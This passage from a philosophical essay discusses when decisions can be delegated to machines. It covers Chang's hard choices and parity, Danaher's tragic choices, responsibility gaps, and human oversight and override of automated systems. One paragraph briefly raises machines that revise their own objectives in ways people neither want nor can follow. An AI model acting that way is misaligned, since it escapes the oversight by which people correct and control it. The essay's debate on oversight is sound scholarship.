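
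In the last study, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Some read that the company had adopted external rules and needed someone to enforce them. Others read that it had no rules yet and needed someone to decide what they should be. Participants rated whether a person or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers favouring the AI. The average was 46.9 for enforcing rules and 34.5 for making them. People were more open to an AI that enforces rules, but 46.9 is still just below the midpoint, so on average they did not prefer the AI to a person for either task. Opinions varied widely.

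These studies measured attitudes, not how well an AI enforces rules. The last study's scenario also made enforcement easy, because its rules "clearly spell out" what counts as acceptable treatment of workers. A real inspector might find a factory where nobody is locked in but workers owe the owner six months' wages for their travel. Whether that counts as forced labour depends partly on what the rule is for.

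### The rules developers write for their models

Developers of language models write rules for nearly every situation their systems might meet, in documents such as OpenAI's "model spec" and Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. These documents are the closest current practice comes to Moor's picture, in which people set the values and machines work within them. But most of the people who set these values are employees of the developer, so the "our" in "our basic goals and values" covers very few of the people the models affect.

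Setting values for a model is also different from getting the model to follow them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and wrote 20 test prompts for each. They used each developer's own model to judge whether its answers complied. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The developers have since replaced these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

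Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI statement required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR on someone in danger, the judging models marked this as a violation because the instructions were too specific. Ahmed and colleagues thought the answers served the statement's purpose and its wording was at fault. In such a case, a model has to give more weight to either the purpose or the wording without guidance from its developers on which to choose.

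More precise wording would help here, but developers don't always want it. According to the Prindle Institute, Claude's constitution generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", because strict rules can fail in complicated situations. This is a sensible way to train a system that will face cases nobody has thought of, but it deliberately leaves part of the specification to the model. Unlike the advertising algorithm, a model that reasons about whether honesty or kindness matters more in a difficult conversation compares values before it answers, and so decides between them in Moor's broad sense, at least for that conversation. Johnson's objection therefore applies more strongly to these systems than to the software Moor knew.

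Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that people who treat a model's output as neutral information may unknowingly import values that came from its training and from the decisions of the company that made it. They cite studies that found consistent political and moral leanings in widely used models, and controlled trials in which models were at least as persuasive as people. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues suggested that people can also underestimate how much models influence them.

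This evidence makes the danger credible but doesn't show how large it is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure people's intentions or self-reported use of AI, not whether they rely on it in important decisions. Koenig and Rone (2026) also observe, in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, that values often enter AI systems unintentionally, at different stages of their development and use.

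### A boundary with degrees

Johnson is right that no clean line separates decisions about means from decisions about values, but decisions can still differ in how much they involve values. The threshold formula may offer a way to measure the difference. Suppose the staff of a clinic agree that a missed cancer is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but can't agree on a figure. Software can still recall every woman whose estimated risk of cancer is above 16.7% and send home every woman whose risk is below 4.8%, because those decisions are right whichever figure in that range is correct. If 30 of every 1,000 women fall between the two thresholds, the disagreement affects only those 30.

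The kidney system looks different by this measure. If people disagreed over the whole range of costs that its designers tested, every kidney with a probability between 10% and 91% would be in dispute. The software could then decide very few cases until somebody had settled the priority. People can often investigate how far a decision depends on values by varying the costs, categories or definitions within reasonable limits and counting how many outcomes change. The town council could do the same by asking for the best bus network under several interpretations of "well".

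People still have to make value judgements to use this method, such as which range of costs is reasonable and whether harmless tumours count as cancer. But they can make these judgements before the software runs and revise them when they see the results. Moor's limit cannot guarantee that the machine will make no value judgements, but it remains useful as an instruction to find such choices and make them ourselves wherever they would change many outcomes or a few important ones.

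The method works less well for language models. A clinic can vary the weights it gives to missed cancers and false alarms and count the women affected, but nobody can list all the values that might matter in millions of conversations. Small choices can also have a large combined effect. If one clinic treats a missed cancer as 5 times as bad as a false alarm, women who disagree can go elsewhere. But if every clinic in the country buys software with that figure built in, it becomes national policy on cancer screening, even though each recall still looks like a technical decision.

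## Who should decide when no option is best?

A clinic that has settled how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm can let software decide which patients to recall. But people sometimes know what they care about and still find that no option is best. A graduate choosing between law and philosophy may know the salaries, the hours and her own tastes, and conclude that neither career is better for her. A machine choosing for her could not miss the best option, because there isn't one. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang nevertheless argues that people need to make such choices themselves. John Danaher, the critic of government by algorithm, argues that some of these choices are burdens that machines could relieve us of.

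### The small-improvement argument

If neither career is better, they might be equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, tests this by improving one option slightly. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by £2,000 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would make law the better choice. Yet the graduate may reasonably find that it changes nothing. The argument runs as follows:

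1. Neither law nor philosophy is better than the other.
2. Law with the raise is better than law without it.
3. Law with the raise is not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy.
5. So law and philosophy are not equally good.

Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Her favourite example is a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, which give very different pleasures of roughly the same overall value. A thimbleful of sorbet, however, would be worse than the pie. Unlike equality, parity allows a law job to be on a par with a philosophy job both with and without a raise, even though the law job is better with the raise.

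A sceptic could say that the graduate doesn't know enough. Chang replies that someone who has tasted two desserts is the authority on which tastes better to her, and can still find that neither is better and that they aren't equal. This reply works for desserts, but nobody can sample two whole careers, so ignorance probably explains part of the difficulty of choosing between them.

### Incomparable or just vague?

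Many philosophers accept the argument without accepting parity. Raz, for instance, thought such options were incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds at all. He thought it could still be rational to choose a pear over an incomparable banana because you want the pear. Chang objects that if wanting the pear matters, it should have counted when the options were first compared, and the pear would then have been better.

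Another explanation is that "better" is vague. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may similarly be indeterminate whether law is the better career. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome separates "soft" cases, which are vagueness, from "hard" cases, which are something else. He points out that the puzzle isn't special to values, because sometimes neither of two colours seems redder, yet they don't seem equally red. Broome considers two of his general arguments for the vagueness view inconclusive, and adds a third that depends on how betterness bears on what we ought to do. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the narrower point that Chang's test can't distinguish incomparable options from vaguely ranked ones. In *Incommensurability as vagueness*, Elson (2017) argues that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about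 these cases.

The dispute matters here because it affects when tossing a coin is permissible. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that if options are incomparable, or their ranking is vague or unknown, nothing about the options themselves forbids choosing at random. She thinks that being on a par never makes a coin toss permissible, though an outside reason such as saving time might.

The fact that it seems wrong to toss a coin for a career is weak evidence for parity. The graduate might have discovered more reasons if she had kept thinking, and she will need motivation for the next thirty years that a coin can't give her. Chang's case against delegation is therefore safer if it rests on what people do when they choose, whichever explanation of hard choices is right.

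### Creating a reason by committing

Chang thinks people can settle a hard choice by committing to an option. Some of the graduate's reasons, such as the lawyer's salary, come from the world. When those reasons are on a par, she can commit to a feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. This act of will creates a new reason, which may make philosophy the right choice for her. A person's existing reasons limit this power, so nobody can use it to create a sufficient reason for murder. The graduate can also drift, as Chang says many law students do, by taking the law job because it is safe or pleases her parents, without committing to it. Chang considers drifting rational too.

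In an interview published as *how to think rationally*, Chang describes her own hardest decision, between law and philosophy. Law offered security and had her family's support, but it bored her. She loved philosophy and "could commit to it". Her story also fits a simpler explanation, that she discovered how much her love of philosophy mattered and didn't create a new reason. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, avoids this dispute by describing the same process as deliberation in which someone with no preference forms one. On Chang's account or Wang's, the chooser gains a reason or preference of her own.

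A machine might be able to predict which option a person would commit to. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts this but argues that the machine's values and the person's will diverge if the person never commits. An app could be 95% sure that the graduate would commit to philosophy, but if it enrolled her, she would be studying philosophy without having committed to it. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares such machines to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of these choices is bad, the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

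However, people can also commit to something that someone else, or luck, has selected. Chang's best example of commitment is new parents, who start to care more about violin lessons than about buying another car. They decided to have a child, but not which child they got. The graduate could also commit to a career that an app had picked. So Chang is right that a machine can't commit for her, but that doesn't mean it can't select for her. If it did, she would lose a chance to ask what she is prepared to stand behind. Losing one chance may not matter much, but someone who let software make all such choices might never ask.

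### Handing hard choices back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and return them to people. She argues that it is too late to confine machines to giving advice, since banks' algorithms have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage.

Chang's example in *how to think rationally* is hiring. Software ranks the candidates on narrow criteria such as loyalty and productivity. Adam is a slow worker whom everyone likes, and Biff is very productive but a poor team player. Ordinary software would put one above the other or choose at random. Chang's software would report that they are on a par, and the hiring committee would then decide whether it could commit to team spirit or productivity. The committee's commitment would also guide later decisions. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simplified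 versions of such systems. The team is also developing an app that takes people through the values at stake in a personal choice and asks what they could commit to.

This would respect Moor's limit, and Chang thinks it would also reduce bias. If software ranks John above Mary when they are on a par, Mary may get a worse-paid job, and her lower pay may later count against her when she applies for a loan. Chang suggests that prejudice has less influence when people discuss abstract values than when they compare individual applicants. She offers no evidence for this, and a committee that already liked Adam could easily decide to prioritize team spirit because that would favor him. It would be safer to settle the priority before anyone saw the names.

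### Why optimisers miss hard choices

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues that machine learning cannot represent parity. A learning system needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and a number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. The system also cannot detect parity by observing people's choices. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, a program that infers values from choices will infer that she likes pie at least as much, when she may find them on a par.

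Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring, for which researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions, many of which conflict. Suppose a program labels candidates strong or weak, and among both men and women, 80% of those labeled strong and 20% of those labeled weak would do the job well. It labels 60 of 100 women strong and 30 of 100 men. The label means the same for both sexes, which is one kind of fairness. But the program labels strong 48 of the 56 women who would do well, or 86%, and only 24 of the 38 men who would, or 63%. Giving good candidates of both sexes the same chance of being labeled strong would require a different standard for men.

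Goodman concludes that rival definitions of fairness are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that delegating this choice is "unconscionable". But conflict alone doesn't show that two definitions are on a par, since one can still be clearly more suitable for a particular job. Goodman also accepts that a system can apply a definition once people have committed to it, so his conclusion leaves much that can be automated.

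Wang separates two tasks that Goodman treats as one. The first is to identify a hard choice by recognising that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal. (Wang calls such options incommensurable, whatever explains why they are related in this way.) The second is to resolve the choice by forming a preference. Wang argues that current AI agents can do neither, because their designers build them to optimise.

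An optimiser with several objectives can combine them using fixed weights, which always produces a winner or a tie. Or it can find the Pareto-optimal options, those for which any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. But these options may be equal, incommensurable, or far apart in value. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, because each is better than the other in some respect.

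As a possible remedy, Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights, each a permissible way of balancing the objectives, and treating a choice as hard when the sets rank the options differently. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 4 for interest, and philosophy the reverse. A raise increases law's security score to 9, and a much larger raise increases it to 11. The table shows the totals if security counts for 40%, 50% or 60%, with interest making up the rest.

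| | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosophy** | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| **Law** | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| **Law with a raise** | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| **Law with a much larger raise** | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

An agent that used only the 50% weight would find a tie and choose law after the first raise. If it used all three weights, it would report a hard choice both before and after that raise, and choose law only after the larger one. So the problem is relying on a single set of weights, and optimisers can help solve it. But, as with the harm of a missed cancer, people have to choose a reasonable range. If the range ran only from 45% to 55%, the agent would choose law after the first raise and never return the choice to the graduate.

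Language models complicate the question, because they can easily describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that they are playing the part of a decision-maker, and that no study has shown they can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. For Chang's purpose, it would be enough for a model to label hard choices accurately. But models can't easily learn this from records of human choices, because a traveller who booked Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or talked herself into it. An app could learn more by asking her whether a slightly cheaper flight to Barcelona would change her mind.

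Two recent studies suggest that models can answer a single dilemma almost the same way every time without having settled priorities across dilemmas. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares people and models on ten conflicts between values, counting only answers that stayed the same when the order of the options was switched. The majority view among people had 52% to 74% support, and where leading models agreed with it, they chose it 87% to 99% of the time. Wasson and Song (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that most sets of models' moral choices fitted only weak or unstable rankings of values. Neither study directly tests for parity, but such firm answers give users little sign that people are divided.

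Even a machine that identified every hard choice couldn't always hand it back to a person. Wang points out that a self-driving car constantly balances safety, comfort and progress, and that handing each hard case to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. The alternatives are to let the machine pick at random or to let it revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build machines that revise their own objectives, which they might do in ways that people don't want and can't follow. Such machines would also breach Moor's limit.

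### The burden of tragic choices

Chang describes hard choices as opportunities to decide who we are, but a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might not want that opportunity. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls a choice tragic when moral obligations or values conflict in a way that no decision can fully resolve, so that something remains owed whatever one does. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were like conflicts between desires, which can persist after we choose. A man who thinks he married on a Friday loses that belief when he learns the date was a Saturday, but if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, choosing Aruba doesn't remove his wish to see New York. Similarly, the doctor still has a duty to the patient she didn't save.

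Danaher describes three ways of coping, each with its costs:

- **Illusionism** means persuading yourself that the choice wasn't tragic. It spares you distress and lets you get on with things, but it rewards ignorance and may collapse when the conflict keeps coming back.
- **Delegation** means getting someone or something else to choose. It can bring in expertise or impartiality, but it may weaken your own moral judgement and concentrate the distress on others. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to.
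- **Responsibilisation** means making the choice yourself and living with it. It develops moral character, but it can bring lasting guilt and invite others to blame you unfairly for a conflict that nobody could have resolved.

Danaher argues that delegating a decision to a machine is less harmful than delegating it to a person, because present machines don't suffer. He thinks this is justified only if the choice is really tragic, people are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs, and they keep enough decisions to exercise their own judgement. To get the benefit, people must also accept that sometimes nobody should bear the usual responsibility for the outcome.

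One of Danaher's replies to critics fits poorly with these conditions. Programmers usually have to state a trade-off precisely, which could make the tragedy more obvious. Danaher answers that designers could sometimes prefer an opaque system, in which the weighing of considerations is hidden. But if nobody can tell how a system weighs a patient's age against the severity of her illness, it is hard to be confident that it handles the trade-off properly. An opaque system may protect the doctor's feelings by creating the kind of illusion whose drawbacks Danaher describes.

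### A career and a liver

Danaher's argument is weak in the graduate's case. Her choice may be stressful, but she has time to think, and she will live with the result whoever chooses. If she regrets giving up philosophy, it won't help much that a machine made the decision. Software can gather information about the jobs and test her priorities with small improvements to either job, and she can make the choice herself.

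Donated livers are different because the people who decide how to distribute them aren't the ones who need them. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of rules for distributing livers in the United States. Sending livers farther gives very sick patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but it takes longer and puts the organs at risk. The researchers could discard any rule that was worse than another on every measure, and they left the choice among the rest to policy makers.

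Suppose one remaining rule would lead to 1,000 deaths a year and leave patients in one region with half the usual access. Another would lead to 1,020 deaths a year and give every region the same access. A strict utilitarian would choose the first rule. Others might think neither is better, and might still think so if the first rule led to 995 deaths instead.

A surgeon can't settle this by deciding who she wants to be, because her commitment gives the patient who loses out no reason to accept the result. A public body with proper authority could openly commit to one rule on everyone's behalf. Software could then apply the rule at any hour, while the liver is still usable, and no surgeon would have to choose between two patients. This follows Chang in choosing the rule by commitment, and it gives the people at the bedside most of the relief Danaher wants for them.

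Letting software learn the rule from people's choices between pairs of patients would be riskier. Researchers have tried this for kidneys, but *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) questions the approach because even one person's judgements may come from values in irreducible conflict. If 55% of respondents chose the younger of two patients only because they had to choose someone, a program that followed the majority would give the younger patient the liver every time.

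### Would a lottery do as well?

Like a machine, a lottery can't suffer, and it is much cheaper to build. Danaher considers three sailors on a raft that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth most. He accepts lotteries in many such cases. But when there are many considerations and they aren't finely balanced, as when a government divides money among hospitals, he prefers a machine that weighs reasons.

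This reply works only if weighing the reasons can show that some options are better than others. In that case, the machine's advantage is ordinary competence, which people can assess with Moor's test. If no option is best even after all the weighing, the machine's choice depends on which of the permissible weights its designers happened to use, and it is no better justified than a choice made by lottery.

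Over many cases, the machine's picks may also be less fair than a lottery's. Imagine 100 pairs of patients, each with an older and a younger patient on a par. A lottery would give about 50 livers to each age group. A program with a slight tilt towards youth would give all 100 to the younger patients, although no single decision was wrong. It may be best for software to rule out the patients who clearly have a weaker claim and for a lottery to choose among the rest. Chang's objection to coin tosses needn't exclude this, since fairness to the patients is a reason for drawing lots that doesn't depend on how the options compare.

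The graduate has no such reason, because neither career has a claim to an equal chance. A coin could still help her if she notices which side she hopes for while it is in the air. In that case she already had a preference, and the choice was easier than she thought.

For livers, someone also has to decide how close patients' expected gains must be for them to enter the same draw. If the draw includes everyone whose expected gain is within a year of the largest, a patient who would gain ten years of life may lose to one who would gain nine. People have to decide before the draw whether giving these patients an equal chance matters more than that extra year of life.

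## What should people keep even where a machine decides better?

When two careers are on a par, a machine can't choose between them better than the graduate can, because neither career is better. Many other decisions have better and worse answers, and a machine may find the better ones more often than people do. Some philosophers argue that even then people should keep some activities for themselves, as well as responsibility for what the machine does and the power to review it and take away its authority.

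### Activities worth doing ourselves

In *Computers in control* (1999), which Weckert (2007) reprinted alongside Moor's article in *Computer Ethics*, Kuflik looks for limits other than Moor's. He imagines a program called Gift-Perfect that stores information about the people you love, works out what would make your mother happy on her birthday, orders it, and pays from your account. Even if she likes its presents more than yours, Kuflik thinks the program misses much of the point, because a present should show that you have thought about her. Effort alone doesn't show this, since a man can go to great lengths to find his wife something that he would like himself.

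Kuflik's other example is a crossword. A program might fill in the grid faster and more accurately, but people do crosswords for the fun of working out the answers. Raz's independence condition protects large choices such as whom to marry, and Kuflik's examples suggest that small choices can matter in a similar way.

In the other essay, *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (2001), Lenman argues that the value of many goods depends on the part humans play in producing them. He imagines a world where human composers have all but disappeared and a computer holds 24 million hours of its own extraordinarily beautiful music. He doubts that this music would interest us as human music does. He thinks the point is easier to see in conversation. A program could respond to news of your pay rise exactly as a friend would, but it would not be pleased for you.

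Lenman extends the argument to ordinary work. An obvious objection is that a car is just a car, whoever or whatever built it. He replies that we should think of everything a person consumes in a lifetime as one enormous meal. If you were the only guest at a dinner party who couldn't bring a dish, you would probably feel uncomfortable, and so might the others. He therefore thinks that a society which needs less labour should shorten everyone's hours rather than have some people do all the work, even if everyone would get an equal share of what they produce.

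The argument is much stronger for conversation than for cars. In lecture notes titled *Computer ethics*, Pinkert suggests that the dinner party may really be an example of inequality, and asks about a party where robots cook everything. No guest would be left out of that party, so Lenman would have to rely on his other claim, that people need to be of use to one another. This is plausible, but people can be useful without building cars, for example by raising children or visiting a sick neighbour.

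Kuflik presents his examples as a challenge to the view that only end results matter. The examples don't refute Moor's test, because "our goals and values" can include how a result comes about. Pinkert notes that we can treat helping to meet one another's needs as part of what makes a life good, or merely as something many people strongly prefer. Either way, losing it is a drawback of using the machine.

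A harder case for the test is a man who lets Gift-Perfect choose his mother's present and uses the time he saves to persuade two friends to choose their mothers' presents themselves. He values showing *his* mother that he cares, so he has done badly by his own values, even though he has increased the number of personally chosen presents. The test gives the right answer as long as he describes his values correctly. Comparing only how much each present pleased its recipient would leave out the main consideration.

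The value of an activity also has to be weighed against other people's interests. A surgeon's love of operating is a poor reason to keep her patients from a robot that would save more of them.

### How much do people value taking part?

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to getting support in emotional distress. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, giving 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

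The average was highest for travel, at 2.40, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task 15% of the time and none of it 16% of the time.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor was related to these answers, holding the others in their model constant. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with a 0.47-point rise in how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with a 0.08-point fall. Between the lowest and highest possible answers, trust therefore goes with a difference of about 1.9 points and worry about fulfilment with a difference of about 0.3.

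So people seem to care about what they would lose by not taking part, but trust matters much more to them. The effect of fulfilment is an average and may differ greatly between areas. Few people would find life emptier if software rebooked their flights, but many might if it wrote their songs. Wheeler and colleagues did not test for such differences.

The survey is weak evidence about what people *should* delegate. The tasks were hypothetical, and 88% of the participants considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. People may also report more trust in a machine because they already want to hand over the task. Above all, people can trust an incompetent machine or distrust an excellent one, so their trust can't replace the evidence of competence that Moor required. The answers are better evidence of what people value, which Moor's test also has to take into account.

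### Who answers for a machine's decision?

A manager who lets a computer decide can still answer for doing so. So even if "a computer can never be held accountable," it doesn't follow that a computer must never make a management decision. That inference appears on a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023).

Moor agreed that computers were not responsible, so he wanted people to keep asking how competent a computer is and why using one is better. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking. Suppose a benefits office could save £2 million a year by letting software decide claims. Six months of testing would cost £200,000 and delay £1 million of savings, and it might show that the office shouldn't use the software at all. The office would bear these costs, but most of the harm from skipping the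 tests would fall on claimants.

Moor thought that neglecting these questions could dehumanise people's lives, either because computers would make decisions that people should make or because people would keep making decisions that computers should make.

Some of the confusion here arises because "responsible" has several senses. Kuflik distinguishes six, which the table illustrates with a hospital where a program sets drug doses.

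| Sense of "responsible" | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Causal | The program's dose made a patient ill. |
| Functional role | Setting doses is the program's part in the system. |
| Moral accountability | Someone must give reasons for the dose, listen to objections, and apologise or make amends if the reasons are inadequate. |
| Praise | Someone took proper care over how the dose would affect the patient. |
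| Role | A doctor has the job of looking after the patient and must answer for how she does it. |
| Oversight | Someone reviews the program's performance and can back it up, override it or suspend it. |

A program can be responsible for causing a result or for performing a function. Kuflik thought that no computer was yet morally accountable, but he did not rule out that one could be in the future. Alrawashdeh thinks computers can never be accountable because they can never grasp the full weight of moral reasons. For now, a hospital that makes a program "responsible for" doses has only given it a function, and people remain accountable for the results.

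### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't predict what the machines will do, so we can't hold anyone morally responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. Matthias's problem mainly concerns knowledge. Suppose the hospital's program learns from new cases and gives a child ten times the right dose. The hospital freely installed the program, but nobody there could have predicted that mistake.

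Moor had made a similar point to Kuflik, that programs can evolve beyond what their programmers wrote. Kuflik replied that the people who made a program capable of changing itself must still, in some sense, bear the ultimate responsibility. This seems right, because although the hospital could not foresee the child's overdose, it could foresee that a program that kept changing would sometimes make dangerous mistakes. The hospital can therefore answer for how well it tested the program and whether it set a maximum dose.

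Machines will still sometimes do harm even when everyone has taken proper care. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Medicine already has similar cases. In Pinkert's example, a doctor prescribes a drug with a tiny, unavoidable and clearly advertised risk, and the drug harms the patient. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the manufacturer could still owe compensation. Danaher even welcomes some gaps, because they relieve people of blame for tragic choices.

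Another solution is to let a machine act only after someone has accepted responsibility for it. Someone will then answer for each mistake, but it may be the wrong person. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 Council of Europe report, that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame for a system they only partly control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Naming a doctor as responsible for the program's doses is fair only if she has the information, time and power to stop a bad one.

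### Reviewing a better decision-maker

Kuflik argues that people can reasonably defer to an expert, human or machine, but must periodically review whether it is doing what they authorised it to do and must be able to revoke its authority. He compares this to seeing a doctor. A patient can accept a diagnosis he couldn't have made himself, but if the doctor is drunk or prescribes something bizarre, the patient should stop deferring. Kuflik recommends staying alert to obvious signs of trouble and doing a full review from time to time, but doesn't expect constant checking.

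This kind of oversight differs from the power to override individual decisions. Suppose computers crash ten of every ten million flights, and human pilots would crash thirty. In six of the ten crashes, the computer makes an obvious error, such as flying towards a mountain in clear weather. If pilots can take over only in such emergencies, they might prevent five of these crashes and cause one by mistake, for a total of six. If they can take over whenever they like, they might still prevent five but cause eight, for a total of thirteen. The limited override is safest on these figures, and Kuflik suggests requiring two crew members to agree before using it. With other figures, having no override might be safer, as in Moor's example of driving.

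Kuflik accepts that people might sometimes have to give up the power to override a machine, but he thinks they can never responsibly give up oversight. He argues that anyone who understood enough to delegate a decision responsibly can also recognise when the arrangement has stopped working, unless their faculties have declined. He thinks Moor would probably agree, since Moor also held that people must keep asking about competence and values.

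The power to revoke a machine's authority to decide can be dangerous. A government that could suspend a vote-counting program on election night might do so whenever it was losing. This is a reason to give the power to an independent court rather than abolish it.

A more serious difficulty is that people may have the power to review a machine and hardly use it. Kuflik describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave a patient in Texas a fatal overdose after an operator corrected a mistyped command. When the patient cried out, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. COMPAS, the risk-assessment software used by American courts, was supposed to be only one part of a judge's decision, but Susienka reports that it has often become the whole basis.

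Wheeler and colleagues cite several studies of people who work with AI advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations but didn't make their joint decisions more accurate. In a 2025 survey, office workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But people don't always approve AI advice out of habit. In another study, clinicians accepted some parts of AI treatment recommendations and rejected others. Most of this research concerns people taking advice, and supervising a machine that acts on its own may be harder.

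A machine's accuracy can make the problem worse. If it makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 200 a day, she will come across a mistake about once a week. Her other checks will find nothing, so she may easily stop looking. Kuflik warns that operators whose only job is to intervene in rare emergencies may be too inattentive to respond when one happens. An employer could test a reviewer's attention by planting known mistakes among the decisions. If she caught only three out of twenty, her approval would be very weak evidence that a decision was right.

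Many people may not ask to keep the final say. Wheeler and colleagues conclude from written answers that people often want an AI agent to do much of the work while a person keeps the final say. But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping approval, review or control. People who wanted no AI involvement didn't get the question that prompted these answers.

### Keeping the skills that review requires

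Review also depends on skills that people may lose once a machine does the work. Kuflik quotes the engineer Henry Petroski on structural design software. Engineers who calculated stresses by hand generally made structures stronger than necessary because the calculations took so long. Software lets engineers trim every part to the minimum weight. If the software's output contains an error, an engineer with no feel for the structure probably won't notice it, and the structure will have less spare strength to make up for it.

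Practice can preserve some of these skills. A hospital could have its radiologists read one scan in twenty before they see the software's answer, and still act on the software's answer. For 10,000 scans, this would mean 500 extra readings, or about 17 hours' work at two minutes each. No patient would get a worse decision, and comparing the radiologists' readings with the software's would reveal any decline in either.

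People don't need to keep every skill a machine replaces, because they can often judge the results without being able to do the work. A hospital can count how many women develop cancer after the software has cleared them, even if none of its staff could read the scans as well. A court that uses software for sentencing can't check it this way, because nobody can say how many of the sentences were correct. Keeping experienced judges is therefore more important than keeping people who can match the software at reading scans.

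### Does dignity require a human decision?

Susienka argues that something is lost when machines make certain high-stakes decisions, even if they always reach the same conclusions as human experts. She is mainly concerned with relationships that carry special duties, such as those between judges and defendants or doctors and patients. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, she holds that people are entitled to "recognition respect" simply because they are human moral agents. When a court sends a man to prison for life, someone should "bear the moral weight" by appreciating what the sentence means for him and endorsing it as their own judgement. Neither a machine nor a judge who merely reports its output does this.

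Susienka thinks that people also lose something when they hand over such decisions. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the defendant in front of her may start to question the law. If citizens leave such decisions to machines, they may stop feeling responsible for the kind of society they live in. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones.

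In a supporting argument, she objects that machines judge people by statistics about others, but she goes too far in claiming that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who knows that a treatment cures nine in ten similar patients knows something useful about the next one, and experienced judges also draw on earlier cases. Her point about recognition doesn't depend on her claim about probability.

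The main objection is that a human decision may harm the person it is meant to respect. Suppose judges wrongly imprison 30 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly imprison only 20. Requiring human decisions would then send ten more people per 1,000 to prison by mistake, and the recognition they received would do little to make up for that. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be best overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. Her argument therefore supports treating the loss of recognition as a serious harm, but not a general ban on AI judges. A compromise would let defendants waive a human decision, although victims also have an interest in how the court reaches its sentence.

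Leaving a decision to someone who feels its weight can also conflict with respect for the person it affects. When patients can't speak for themselves, relatives often have to say whether the patient would want resuscitation, and they get this wrong in about a third of cases. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to train an AI agent to make this decision for them in five scenarios. The participants agreed with the agent's choices 86.7% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one for relatives, because the participants had just told the agent their preferences and could still speak for themselves. But six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them, so if a human had to decide, it might be a stranger.

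If the agent did as well with real patients, following it could respect a patient's wishes better than asking a loving daughter who got them wrong. Some participants wanted the agent to decide and a person to sign off. This could meet Susienka's demand, but only if the person signing considered what the decision meant for that patient and was prepared to refuse.

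## How much of the rest could be automated?

Moor expected his limit to leave a "wide range" of other decisions that computers might one day justifiably make, because people rarely decide to change their basic values.

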